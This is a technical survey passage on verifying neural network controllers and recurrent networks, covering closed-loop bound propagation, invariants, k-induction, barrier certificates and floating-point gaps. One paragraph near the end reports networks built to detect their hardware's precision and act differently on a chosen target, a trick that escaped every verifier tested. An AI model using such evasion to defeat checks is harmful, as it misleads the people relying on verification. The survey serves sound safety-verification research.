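Earlier tools for verifying a neural network controller together with its plant either analyzed the two separately, which lost the connections between them, or put both into one mixed-integer problem, which became too large. *Closing the Loop*, published by Samuel Akinwande, Mykel Kochenderfer and Clark Barrett in September 2026, introduces CLIPPER, a tool that unrolls the whole closed loop into one graph for linear bound propagation. This allows a bound at step 50 to be written in terms of the starting state.

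The plant's nonlinear terms need extra work. In the simple car model from the third section, one such term is speed multiplied by the cosine of the heading. A standard bound propagation tool bounds the cosine first and then the product, while CLIPPER encloses the whole term between two planes in one step. In a test on this model without any splitting, bounding the operations separately produced a set of states about 3.3 times smaller in volume but took seven times as long. CLIPPER's approach is looser but leaves more time for splitting.

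CLIPPER can split the set of states at any time step, including the start. With a limit of 96 pieces, this gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states, but took 15 to 25% longer.

The tests used 12 problems from the 2025 edition of ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems. The specification holds in eight of them, and this table shows how many seconds three tools took to prove each one. CORA tracks sets of states through the network and the plant, and OvertPoly uses mixed-integer programming.

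| Problem | Steps | Hidden neurons in the controller | CLIPPER | CORA | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 50 | 5 layers of 20, ReLU | 0.5 | 60.4 | 12.0 |
| Cart with rotating actuator | 20 | 3 layers of 100, ReLU | 0.7 | 2.0 | 562 |
| Car reaching a goal | 50 | 1 layer of 500, ReLU | 79.1 | 13.3 | 3,941 |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 30 | 3 layers of 64, sigmoid | 3.5 | no proof | not supported |
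| Robot navigation, standard | 30 | 2 layers of 64, ReLU | 865 | 265 | not supported |
| Robot navigation, robust | 30 | 2 layers of 64, ReLU | 106 | 7.4 | not supported |
| Quadrotor | 50 | 3 layers of 64, sigmoid | no proof | no proof | not supported |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 | 2 layers of 256, tanh | no proof | no proof | not supported |

CLIPPER proved six of the eight. The specification fails in the other four problems, and there the researchers measured how quickly each tool could compute the set of reachable states. CLIPPER computed it for all four, for a total of 10 of the 12 problems. CORA solved eight, immrax seven, and CROWN-Reach, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, a second mixed-integer tool, four each. No other tool solved a problem that CLIPPER couldn't.

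The two mixed-integer tools scored low mostly because they could not handle eight of the 12 problems. Their encoding requires ReLU controllers, which excludes seven problems, and an aircraft model with 12 state variables was too large for them. Both tools found an answer on each of the remaining four.

CORA was faster than CLIPPER on the car and on both navigation problems, by a factor of 14 on the robust one. It also computed the smallest final set on six of the 12 problems, compared with two for CLIPPER. CLIPPER's developers think this is because their tool describes the states at each step as an upright box, and wrapping makes the box looser when the vehicle turns. CORA uses zonotopes, which are shapes whose sides can lean and which remain zonotopes when turned. CLIPPER makes up for the looser boxes with more splitting, which takes time. CROWN-Reach was also faster than CLIPPER on the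 rigid-body problem, taking 2.4 seconds against 3.5.

CORA did worse on systems with many state variables. It gave no usable answer for the rigid body, which has six, or for the aircraft, which has 12.

In closed loops with small controllers and nonlinear plants, the huge number of ReLU combinations may not be the main obstacle. CLIPPER makes the split it estimates will help most. Across all 12 problems it never split a neuron, and most of the looseness came from the plant.

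The two navigation controllers have the same layers, but training made the second one robust to disturbances. CLIPPER verified the second controller 8 times faster than the first, and CORA verified it 36 times faster, so how a network is trained can matter as much as its size.

The ranking warrants caution. The researchers converted the original continuous-time problems to fixed time steps with a simple approximation, so a proof applies only to the converted system. CORA, immrax and CROWN-Reach competed as continuous-time tools, and CROWN-Reach needed code changes before it could run. CLIPPER's developers ran the comparison themselves, although they checked each rival's settings against those it had used in competition.

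Controllers that use camera images remain much harder to verify. The CLIPPER paper describes an earlier attempt to verify an emergency braking system in which one network generates an image from the distance to an obstacle and another decides how hard to brake. That method could unroll at most three control steps, and 38.7% of the states had neither a proof nor a failure found by simulation.

### Recurrent networks over longer sequences

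A verifier called POPQORN introduced linear bounds for recurrent networks in 2019. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) starts from POPQORN and points out that the gap between a curve and its enclosing lines carries through the hidden state into every later step, so the bounds become looser as the sequence gets longer.

Their method splits the input ranges of a few neurons at selected time steps. It considers only neurons whose range includes 0, where the enclosing lines fit worst, and ranks them by their estimated effect on the final answer. It then splits the top candidates, earliest first, because tightening an early step also tightens the steps that follow. It cuts a ReLU's range at 0. In their tests on LSTM networks, it cuts the range of each sigmoid or tanh at the point that leaves the smallest area between the lines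 enclosing the curve.

Lin and Hong tested whether small changes to an input sequence could change a network's classification. They fed images to the network in pieces and increased the allowed change in steps of 0.001 until POPQORN's bounds could no longer prove that the classification stays the same. They then tried splitting at that size. For networks with 64 hidden units, splitting rescued this many of 50 failed proofs:

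| Time steps | ReLU | tanh |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 30 |
| 12 | 26 | 15 |
| 24 | 12 | 11 |
| 32 | 12 | 4 |

Splitting succeeds less often as the sequence gets longer, because a fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of the total error. On a second data set, of pen strokes, splitting made no failed proofs succeed for tanh networks with 128 units and 35 or 40 steps. For LSTMs with 4 to 32 units, it worked in between 8 and 15 cases out of 50 at seven steps, the longest LSTM sequence tested.

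Proving a case at a size where POPQORN failed may also be a small gain, because that size may be only 0.001 more than POPQORN could prove. The method is sound but incomplete.

Another approach bounds the sensitivity of the whole unrolled network. In the fourth section, combining the Lipschitz constants of single steps gave a useless bound for a larger network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (Hamelbeck and Schiffer, 2025) uses semidefinite programming, a form of optimization over matrices, to compute one constant for all the steps together. If the constant is L and a normal run's output is a distance m from the safety limit, no change smaller than m/L in the inputs and starting memory can make the output unsafe.

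The tests used networks that predict the levels in a set of connected tanks. The bound was about 1% above the greatest sensitivity found by sampling and searching for short sequences, and about 30% above it for longer ones. This is much closer than the step-by-step calculation would suggest, but the researchers had trained the networks to be stable, so that the effect of a disturbance does not keep growing. In an unstable network, the constant itself can grow without limit as the sequence gets longer.

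### Carrying exact sets from step to step

Bound propagation trades some precision for speed. Another way to reach longer horizons is to compute the exact set of reachable states at each step and reuse it for the next.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, applied bounded model checking to controllers with two state variables. Their method divides the plane of possible states into polygons so that the network is a single linear function on each one. If the plant is also linear, each polygon of current states maps to a polygon of next states, and the tool only has to calculate where the corners go. It checks whether any new polygon overlaps the unsafe region, then repeats the process from the new polygons.

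The number of polygons can be far smaller than the number of ReLU combinations. Sotoudeh and Thakur applied the method to a network from the ACAS Xu collision avoidance system, letting two of its five inputs vary, and found between 31,000 and 39,000 linear pieces. Computing them took 10 to 13 seconds.

They compared their method with Reluplex on three controllers, with a limit of one hour:

| Controller | Steps checked with polygons | Steps checked with Reluplex |
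|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 51, where it found a violation | 2 |
| Quadcopter | 25 | 6 |
| Satellite | 13 | 4 |

Sotoudeh and Thakur attribute the gap mainly to reuse. The polygon method extends the previous result by one step, while Reluplex had to start again for every horizon. The comparison therefore reflects how they used the solver as much as the solver itself.

The pendulum result also shows that failures can appear late. The controller kept every run safe for 50 steps and failed at the 51st, many more steps than Reluplex could check.

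This approach with polygons was exact only because the problems were two-dimensional, the plants were linear, and a "hard" version made of three straight pieces replaced each tanh. A pendulum with the real sine, or a controller with the real tanh, would not map polygons to polygons.

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) extends the idea to more dimensions and to networks with memory. It uses hybrid zonotopes, which are zonotopes with added variables that can only be −1 or 1. One hybrid zonotope can describe many separate pieces, so it can represent a ReLU exactly. The sets contain pairs of states, a starting state and the state it leads to after t steps. This keeps the connection to the starting state, which a sequence of boxes would lose.

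Zhang and Xu describe their method as working without unrolling because it never builds one large feedforward network. However, the description of the reachable set still grows with the horizon, since every unstable ReLU at every step adds a binary variable. These variables encode the same combinations of ReLU cases that an unrolled network would contain, and checking whether the set touches the unsafe region is a mixed-integer problem over them.

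To limit this growth, the user can cap the number of two-valued variables. The method then replaces some ReLUs with Ehlers's triangle from the third section. For a ReLU whose input lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the triangle has area −l·u/2. Zhang and Xu keep the ReLUs with the largest areas exact and replace the others, because replacing those adds the least error.

The main example has two connected carts and covers five steps. One recurrent network with 4 memory units imitates the carts, and another with 8 imitates the controller. By the fifth step there were nine unstable ReLUs, so the exact set of reachable states needed nine two-valued variables. Using only two gave a larger set that still contained every reachable state. The method can also work backwards from an unsafe region to find every starting state that leads there in five steps, whereas a solver's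 SAT answer gives only one such run. As with the pendulum in the second section, the result is exact for the networks but not necessarily for the system they imitate.

### What SMT keeps and what it gives up

SMT solvers still have an advantage when a system makes many discrete choices. In the VerticalCAS example from the second section, the pilot can respond to each instruction in three ways, which gives 59,049 response sequences over ten steps. An SMT formula describes each choice with an "or", and one learned clause may rule out thousands of sequences. Bound propagation could treat each sequence separately, which is slow, or use one range that covers all three responses. The range is sound, but it includes responses the pilot never makes, which could cause a false alarm.

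SMT also used to be one of the few ways to reason about the network and the plant together. CLIPPER has narrowed that advantage by putting both into one graph. Its bounds keep only linear relations between variables, while an SMT formula keeps the exact equations, but these are of little use if the solver times out.

Both SMT solvers and other verification methods can produce concrete violations. A branch-and-bound verifier can test individual points as it searches, and α,β-CROWN returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". For the four failing ARCH-COMP problems, CLIPPER's developers found evidence of the failures by sampling runs. SMT solvers for nonlinear arithmetic often return only a candidate solution or delta-sat, but they can still find rare violations that sampling would miss, especially ones that depend on an unusual sequence of choices.

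SMT-based checking scales poorly. In 2015, iSAT3 checked the harder property of the cart-pole system over ten steps with a controller of 26 nodes. In 2026, CLIPPER verified a sigmoid controller with 192 hidden neurons and a nonlinear plant over 30 steps in 3.5 seconds. The change is large, though the comparison is only a rough measure of progress because the systems and computers differ.

Each approach has also started to use techniques from the other, such as clause learning in NeuralSAT and GPUs in GANRA. None of the tools described here combines clause learning over discrete choices with GPU bounds on a nonlinear closed loop, though a solver that did would address several causes of growth at once.

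No tool could verify the largest controller in the ARCH-COMP tests, which has about 67,000 weights. Some of today's large language models have around a trillion.

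## Can a bounded result be extended to all time?

An UNSAT answer at horizon k does not rule out a violation at step k + 1. In the one-neuron network, h never exceeds 0.70. Unrolling can confirm this only one horizon at a time, but a query about a single step can prove it for all horizons.

### One query for every horizon

Suppose h is at most 0.70. The next input is at most 0.5, so the next value is at most tanh(0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5) = tanh(0.85) = 0.691, which is again below 0.70. The network starts at 0, so h is at most 0.70 after one step, therefore also after two, and so on without end. The solver only has to show that this formula is UNSAT:

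h ≤ 0.70 ∧ −0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 ∧ h′ = tanh(0.5·h + x) ∧ h′ > 0.70

The values up to 0.70 form an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains the starting states and that no step can leave. In the notation of the first section, a set J proves safety for all time if

I(s) ⇒ J(s)
J(s) ∧ T(s, s′) ⇒ J(s′)
J(s) ⇒ ¬U(s)

The formula contains one copy of the network, however long the system runs. But someone has to find J, and the set of safe states often doesn't work as J. For example, the property that the memory never rises by more than 0.9 in one step is true, since the largest rise in any run is about 0.843. But if the solver may start from any memory between −1 and 1, it can choose −0.95 and an input of 0.5. The next value is tanh(0.025) ≈ 0.025, a rise of about 0.975. The property doesn't exclude −0.95, even though no run reaches it.

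We can exclude it by adding the fact that h also never falls below −0.70, which follows by symmetry. The largest possible rise from any memory between −0.70 and 0.70 is 0.849, so this invariant proves the property.

### k-induction

k-induction can sometimes do without the extra fact. It assumes that the last k states were safe, instead of only the last one, and has two parts:

- Base case: an ordinary bounded check shows that the first k states of every run are safe.
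- Step case: no sequence of k safe states, starting anywhere, leads to an unsafe one.

The formula for the step case is

¬U(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ ¬U(s₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬U(sₖ₋₁) ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ U(sₖ)

If the solver returns UNSAT for both the base case and the step case, the system is safe for all time. The result doesn't depend on the horizon because the initial condition I doesn't appear in the step case.

To express the bound of 0.9 on the memory's rise, a state must contain both the previous and current memory. With k = 1, the step case fails because of starting points such as −0.95. With k = 2, any counterexample must include one more network step before the large rise. That step brings the memory to at least tanh(−1) = −0.762 from any earlier value. The largest rise from there is 0.880, so the step case is UNSAT. The base case is easy because the first rise is at most 0.462.

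The step case can also fail for every k on a safe system. Consider a neuron without inputs that computes h′ = tanh(1.5·h), starts at h = 0 and is unsafe above 0.5. It stays at 0 forever, but the step case lets the solver start from any safe value. If it chooses 0.001, h stays below 0.5 for 15 steps and exceeds it at the 16th. For a larger k, the solver can choose a smaller positive value. The invariant h = 0 proves safety in one query, but k-induction never finds it. In a system with finitely many states, requiring all the states in the sequence to be different guarantees that k-induction eventually succeeds. That doesn't help here, because the values on the way up to 0.5 are already all different.

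A proof by inductive invariant or k-induction may fail because the property is false or because the invariant is too weak, so the failure is not evidence of a violation. Safety over all time is undecidable for these systems, so no search for invariants can always succeed. k-induction needs k copies of the network, and its step case has no starting state to narrow the variables' ranges, so it can be harder to solve than a bounded check of the same length.

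In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (2021), Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues applied bounded model checking to learned controllers for internet congestion, video streaming and job scheduling. Using their tool, whiRL, they proved that the controllers meet some natural requirements and found scenarios in which they violate others. In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Amir, Schapira and Katz added k-induction and a partly automated search for invariants to create whiRL 2.0. These additions let them prove properties that earlier tools could not handle.

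### Invariants that grow with time

Jacoby and colleagues automate the search for invariants by fixing their form in advance. They bound each memory unit of a ReLU network by a multiple of the number of elapsed steps. In the example from the second section, a neuron adds inputs between −3 and 3 to its memory m, and we ask whether the output can reach 16 within five steps. The candidate invariant is m ≤ 3(t − 1), where t counts the steps from 1.

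To check it, they turn the recurrent network into a feedforward one of nearly the same size. The memory becomes an ordinary input, and one more input represents the time t. A feedforward verifier, in their case Marabou, then answers two queries:

1. Assuming m ≤ 3(t − 1), can the neuron's new value exceed 3t? It can't, because 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t. The candidate is an invariant.
2. Assuming the invariant and 1 ≤ t ≤ 5, can the output reach 16? It can't, because it is at most 3 × 4 + 3 = 15.

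For a single memory unit, the tool finds the multiple by binary search, loosening the bound if the first query fails and tightening it if the second fails. Units in the same layer are harder because their bounds depend on one another. In one of the paper's examples, one unit's bound of 8(t − 1) holds only while the other unit's bound is 0. The bound of 0 turns out to be wrong, and raising it to 2(t − 1) invalidates the first unit's bound. A mixed-integer solver therefore chooses all the multiples for a layer together.

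On a small network, the tool answered a 180-step query in 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling tool by Akintunde and colleagues had not finished after 24 hours. The main test used six speaker recognition networks with about 220 neurons each, of which only 2, 4 or 8 per recurrent layer had memory. The queries tested whether changing each input value by up to 0.01 could make the second most likely speaker overtake the first, for horizons from 2 to 20 steps. The tool finished all 2,850 queries, with a median time of 5.4 seconds, and proved that this could not happen in 1,919 of them (67%). The other 931 are unresolved, because either the network is vulnerable or the invariants were too weak.

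The inputs were random points held constant over time, so the results may not carry over to real speech. The tool also proved fewer properties at longer horizons. Its bounds keep growing with t, while the neurons' values usually don't. For the one-neuron network, for example, the tightest valid bound of this form is about 0.462·(t − 1), which allows a memory of 0.924 at the third step and an output of 0.745. That bound would prove the 0.70 limit for two steps but not three, although the constant bound h ≤ 0.70 proves it for every step.

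A bound that grows with time can't remove the horizon either, because the second query still needs an upper limit on t. The limit is unavoidable for the adding neuron, since six inputs of 3 bring its output to 18.

### Recurrent controllers without a time limit

*Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) proposes a one-step check for recurrent ReLU controllers in a closed loop. The algorithm collects every action that the controller could take while the environment is in the safe set. If none of these actions can lead out of the set, the set is an inductive invariant and the system is safe forever. The check is sound, but it cannot prove many safe systems safe. For instance, the safe set may include a state in which a cart is at the edge of its track and moving outwards. No action can keep the cart inside the set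 from that state, so the check fails even if no run ever reaches it.

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, extended this to several agents and to linear temporal logic (LTL), which can express "always", "eventually" and "until" without a step limit. They use a different method depending on what has to be shown:

- A bounded check can refute "always" with one bad run, and can prove "eventually" if every run reaches the goal within k steps.
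- A lasso can refute "eventually". It is a run that returns to an exact earlier state, including the memory, without having reached the goal. The run can then repeat the loop forever.
- An inductive invariant can prove "always".

The search for invariants proceeds from two directions. The first starts with the initial states and repeatedly adds the states reachable in one more step, until a step adds nothing new. In the one-neuron network, this search never ends because the largest reachable value rises a little at every step.

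The second search starts from all conceivable states and applies the step repeatedly. If the memory h starts anywhere up to 1, it is at most 0.762 after one step, 0.707 after two and 0.693 after three. From the third step on, h is therefore below 0.70 wherever it started, and a bounded check covers the earlier steps.

Hosseini and colleagues tested the invariant search on a cart-pole system, with up to nine steps per search and a limit of 10,000 seconds. The pole had to stay within a given angle of vertical, and the cart within one unit of the centre, forever. They tried four angles from π/40 to π/10:

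| Recurrent controller | Result |
|---|---|
| One layer of 16 units | Violated all four limits; each search took under 3 seconds |
| Two layers of 16 units | Proved safe for all four limits, in 5 to 12 seconds each |
| One layer of 32 units | Proved safe for π/40 in 41 seconds; out of time for π/30 and π/10 |

The timeouts in the last row are strange. A pole that always stays within π/40 of vertical also stays within π/10, so the first proof already covers the wider limits. The search for π/20 ran for 7,571 seconds. Small changes to a query can evidently greatly change the search time, so these times are a poor guide to how hard other properties will be to check.

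A second test checked whether a swinging pendulum always eventually reaches an upright position. The searches covered up to 20 steps. For the network with two layers of ten units, three of the four searches ran out of time. In both tests, piecewise-linear approximations replaced the sines and cosines in the physics.

For bounded checks, the tool first computes ranges for all neurons over time, so that the mixed-integer problem only has to split the unstable ReLUs. The test was a lunar lander with a controller of two layers of 32 units. These are the seconds needed to check that its angle is less than π/30 after a given number of steps:

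| Steps | Unrolling (2019) | Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023) | Hosseini and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 414 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,649 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 9 | out of time | 776 | 235 |
| 10 | out of time | 1,392 | 396 |

The paper reports an order-of-magnitude improvement over earlier work. This holds against unrolling, and against the 2023 method for the first few steps, where the ranges alone can settle the question. At nine and ten steps, the new tool is only two to four times faster than the 2023 method. In another test, with two or four agents moving towards landmarks, solving time grew almost exponentially over nine steps. Better encodings can therefore lengthen the horizon somewhat, but they don't replace an invariant.

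### Lyapunov and barrier certificates

Control engineers usually describe an invariant by a function instead of a set. A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that is at most 0 on every initial state and above 0 on every unsafe state. For a system that moves in steps, s′ = F(s), it must also satisfy

B(s) ≤ 0 ⇒ B(F(s)) ≤ 0

The states with B(s) ≤ 0 then form an inductive invariant. In the one-neuron network, B(h) = h − 0.70 works.

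*A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) gives the continuous-time version. B must be decreasing along the system's trajectories wherever B = 0, so no trajectory can cross that boundary from the safe side.

A Lyapunov function V proves that the system settles at a target state. It is 0 at the target, and everywhere else it is positive and gets smaller at each step, so V(F(s)) < V(s). If the one-neuron network receives only inputs of 0, V(h) = h² is a Lyapunov function because each step at least halves h, which cuts h² to a quarter or less. To prove that every run from a given region settles at the target, one must also find a level β such that the set of states with V(s) ≤ β contains the region and the conditions hold throughout that set.

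None of these conditions requires unrolling. Edwards and colleagues use neural networks as candidates for the certificate and the controller, and train them together until an SMT solver, such as dReal, finds no counterexample. They note that a barrier certificate of their form is known to exist for every safe system. So if the search fails on a safe system, a certificate exists, but training didn't find it, the solver couldn't confirm it, or the chosen network can't represent it.

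Li and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to check the same conditions, by proving that V(s) − V(F(s)) is positive over a box of states. The barrier condition contains an "if", but it follows from a single inequality that the verifier can check over the whole box:

max(B(s), −B(F(s))) > 0

Both tools have difficulty near the target of a Lyapunov function, because the decrease shrinks to zero there. With V(h) = h², one step reduces V by about 0.75·h². If dReal uses a tolerance of 0.001, it can return delta-sat for any h within about 0.037 of 0, even though V decreases there. Users therefore leave out a small region around the target or accept a small tolerance, as Li and colleagues do. If they leave out a region, the proof shows only that the state gets close to the target, unless a separate argument covers the omitted region.

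In the sixth section's comparison on barrier certificates, Vertovec and colleagues' tool, which uses linear bounds, was more than 300 times faster than dReal. It works in a similar way to α,β-CROWN.

### A dosing controller that never exceeds the limit

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between a network verifier and a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. The network was trained to choose doses of the antibiotic vancomycin every 12 hours. Too high a concentration in the blood can damage the kidneys. The ReLU network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, and its inputs are the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

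In their model, the concentration from a dose D rises as the body absorbs the drug and then falls:

C(D, t) = D·kₐ/(V·(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑ·t) − e^(−kₐ·t))

Here kₐ and kₑ are the rates of absorption and elimination, and V is the volume in which the drug spreads. This is nonlinear in the time t, but for a given patient the peak always comes at the same time after a dose, and its height is a constant K times D. So if c is the current concentration and f(c) the dose the network chooses, it is enough to check that

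c + K·f(c) ≤ the safe limit

This condition is linear in the network's output, so Marabou can verify it for all allowed inputs. The proof for all time is an induction over the number of doses, done in the proof assistant Rocq. The interval between doses is at least as long as the time to the peak, so the concentration from all earlier doses is already falling when the patient receives a new one. The total therefore never exceeds c + K·f(c), and the limit holds after every dose.

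Marabou couldn't handle the mix of strict and non-strict inequalities that this check produces, so the researchers instead required the dose to be small enough to count as zero for concentrations within 1% of the limit.

The result covers an unlimited number of doses and a nonlinear plant, which no bounded check could do. However, the total in the theorem contains only doses that the controller has given. Drug already in the blood at the start affects the first dose, but the theorem leaves it out of later totals. The same argument should extend to totals that include it. The property also doesn't rule out underdosing. A network that prescribed almost no vancomycin would pass, and Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well theirs treats patients. The Rocq proof also assumes Marabou's answer is correct instead of checking a proof of it.

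The approach worked because the researchers found an invariant whose network part is linear. They expect the approach to work for other oral drugs, since only the constants change, but note that not every system has such an invariant.

### Inputs of any length

For some recurrent layers, the invariant comes from a formula and no search is necessary. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, studied when simple interval bounds stay useful however long the input is. Many state-space models update each number in their memory by

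h(t+1) = a·h(t) + u

where a lies between 0 and 1, and both a and u depend on the input but not on h. If a is fixed at 0.5 and u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, h can never leave the range from −1 to 1, because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1. In general, if u is at most r in size, the limit is r/(1 − a).

The same formula shows how a bounded check can mislead. With a = 0.999 and u at most 0.001, h is below 0.01 after ten steps but can eventually approach 1. Xie and Alanwar found that training for robustness on short inputs can mislead in the same way in some models, because slowing a memory's updates makes it look harmless over any fixed number of steps.

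Whether intervals work depends on the type of recurrence:

| Recurrence | Examples | Interval bounds over time |
|---|---|---|
| Each memory value multiplied by a number from 0 to 1 | Mamba, minGRU, some S4D models | Repeating the step adds no looseness of its own |
| Memory values rotate in pairs | Other S4D models | Can grow without limit even if the memory shrinks |
| Gates depend on the memory | LSTM, GRU | Can grow even if the memory's true range shrinks |

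The second row is the wrapping effect from the previous section. In one example, each step rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 15%, yet the enclosing box grows by 20%. Disks avoid this growth because a rotated disk is still a disk. For LSTM and GRU networks, Xie and Alanwar found no shape of fixed size that works for all lengths. When they changed a single word 128 or more words before the end of the input, they could no longer use intervals to prove anything about the output.

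Even in the first row, the looseness within a single step can be large. Xie and Alanwar tested small two-layer models that classify film reviews, with a repeated block of text before each review. They wanted to prove that replacing words with synonyms never changes the answer, however many times the block repeats. When they included this proof as a goal in training and limited how long the memory could last, minGRU-type models classified 83.7% of reviews correctly and the proof succeeded for 72.2%. Two of three Mamba models trained the same way fell below 78% accuracy.

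These models lose memory in exchange for the guarantee. After 4,096 further words, they retained no detectable trace of the review. The guarantee also covers only repetitions of a given block. The method proved nothing when the text before the review could be any sequence drawn from a set of just eight words.

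## Does a proof about the formula hold for the deployed system?

An invariant can extend a proof to all time, but the proof is still about a formula. The system that engineers deploy can differ from the formula in four ways:

| Gap | What can go wrong | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | A simulator's time steps replace continuous motion | Validated integration, which bounds the error of every step |
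| Arithmetic | The network rounds its numbers, but the solver assumes exact ones | A margin larger than the rounding error, or a check of the network's code |
| Solver | A bug or rounding error produces a wrong answer | A proof that a separate program can check |
| Property | The real inputs, physics or dangers differ from the stated ones | Wider ranges in the formula, and monitoring during use |

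### From a simulator to a physical plant

The laws of motion give rates of change, and a simulator turns them into steps. The simplest method, Euler's, assumes the rate stays constant during each step. Take a quantity x that starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its current value. With steps of 0.1 seconds, Euler's method multiplies x by 1.1 each time, which gives 2.594 after one second. The true value is e, or about 2.718. A solver given a BMC formula built from Euler steps would therefore prove that x stays below 2.7 for one second, which is false for the true x.

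Runge-Kutta methods are much more accurate. The standard one gives 2.718280 here, about two millionths too low. But Scheibler and colleagues included no term for this error in their cart-pole formula, so even a flawless solver could prove a property that doesn't hold for the differential equations.

Validated integration adds the missing term. For the first step of the example, it works like this:

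1. Guess a range that should contain x during the whole step, such as 1 to 1.2.
2. Check the guess. If x is in this range, it grows at a rate of at most 1.2, so it rises by at most 0.12 in 0.1 seconds. That keeps it within 1 to 1.12, inside the guessed range. A standard theorem on differential equations then guarantees that the true solution stays there for the whole step.
3. Tighten the value at the end. Taylor's theorem gives x(0.1) = 1 + 0.1 + (0.1²/2)·r, where r is the second derivative of x at some moment during the step. For this equation the second derivative equals x itself, so r lies between 1 and 1.12, and x(0.1) lies between 1.105 and 1.1056.

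Repeating this for ten steps puts x between 2.714 and 2.729, which shows that x exceeds 2.7. The range from step 2 also covers the time between steps, when a system can briefly enter and leave the unsafe region without a simulator detecting it.

In a BMC formula, the step relation then allows any next state within the calculated range. dReal, which accepts differential equations as constraints, relies on such enclosures. They widen the ranges, which makes the dependency problem and the wrapping effect worse. In the cart-pole equations, friction on the rail also reverses abruptly when the cart changes direction, and Taylor's theorem doesn't apply across such a jump. A validated tool has to find the range of times at which the reversal can happen and handle the motion before and after it separately.

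### When rounding changes the answer

Machine learning libraries normally use 32-bit floating-point numbers, and small devices often use fixed-point numbers with far fewer bits. Converting a network to such a format is called quantization. Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, give a small example:

y = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂)

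Suppose a device accepts an input if y is at least 2.7. For x₁ = 0.749 and x₂ = 0.498, exact arithmetic gives y = 2.745, so the device should accept. With six bits after the binary point, every number is a multiple of 1/64. If the device rounds the inputs down, they become 0.734375 and 0.484375, y is 2.6875, and the device rejects. If it rounds them to the nearest multiple, they become 0.75 and 0.5, y is 2.75, and the device accepts.

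In a recurrent network, rounding affects every step. The next table shows the largest reachable h in the one-neuron network, first exactly and then with four bits after the binary point, rounding after the halving and again after tanh:

| Step | Exact | Rounded down | Rounded to nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |
| 2 | 0.624 | 0.5625 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.671 | 0.625 | 0.6875 |
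| 4 | 0.683 | 0.625 | 0.6875 |

The exact network exceeds 0.65 at step 3, but the version that rounds down never does. If the limit is 0.68, the exact network is safe for three steps, but the version that rounds to nearest is not. So a proof or a counterexample computed over the real numbers may not hold for the device.

Floating-point errors are much smaller, but they depend on the order of operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives an example in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. Evaluated from left to right with rounding down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next, so a deployed network may give different outputs for the same input. Outward rounding inside the solver doesn't help, because it only guarantees that the bounds contain the exact result, which may differ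 from the device's result.

An attacker can exploit the difference between the formula and the deployed system. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or order of operations on the machine they run on and behave differently on a chosen target. Every verifier they tested missed this. Ordinary networks are less worrying. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) translated networks from the VNN-COMP competition into C code, reran the known counterexamples, and reproduced a violation for 206 of 208 unsafe properties. This result doesn't measure how often a "safe" result would fail to hold for the deployed system.

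One remedy is to prove the property with a margin. If rounding changes each new state by at most ε, the error builds up the same way as a solver's tolerance δ in the fourth section. In the one-neuron network, it stays below 2ε. If ε is 10⁻⁶, a generous allowance for 32-bit arithmetic, the total error is below 0.000002. The exact h never exceeds about 0.688, so the rounded h never exceeds 0.70 either. This argument covers any order of operations for which the bound ε holds. It fails when the margin is too small or the network magnifies errors.

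### Checking the code

The other remedy is to verify the program that the device runs. Sena and colleagues did this with ESBMC, a bounded model checker for C programs. ESBMC unrolls the program's loops, which run a fixed number of times in network code, and translates each instruction into a constraint. The user marks the inputs as unknown and adds "assume" statements, which restrict the inputs, and "assert" statements, which specify what must be true of the outputs. ESBMC then uses an SMT solver to search for inputs that satisfy every "assume" and violate an "assert".

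The solver treats each number as a bit vector, a fixed-length row of bits, so addition and multiplication round and overflow exactly as they do on the device. It can translate the whole formula into a SAT problem, as it would for a digital circuit.

Exponentials are hard for SMT solvers to handle, so Sena and colleagues replaced sigmoid and tanh with lookup tables. To keep the error below ε over a range of length R, a curve with a maximum slope of λ needs at least 1 + R·λ/ε entries. For the sigmoid between −20 and 20, with ε = 0.01, that is 1 + 40 × 0.25/0.01 = 1,001. The table introduces an error, so the result is exact only if the device uses the same table.

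Finer tables reduce this error but slow the solver down. In 156 checks on two tiny networks, one for classifying irises and one for recognizing vowels, tables with two decimal places led to 62 counterexamples. All 62 also worked on the original curves. With three decimal places, ESBMC ran out of memory in all 62 of those cases.

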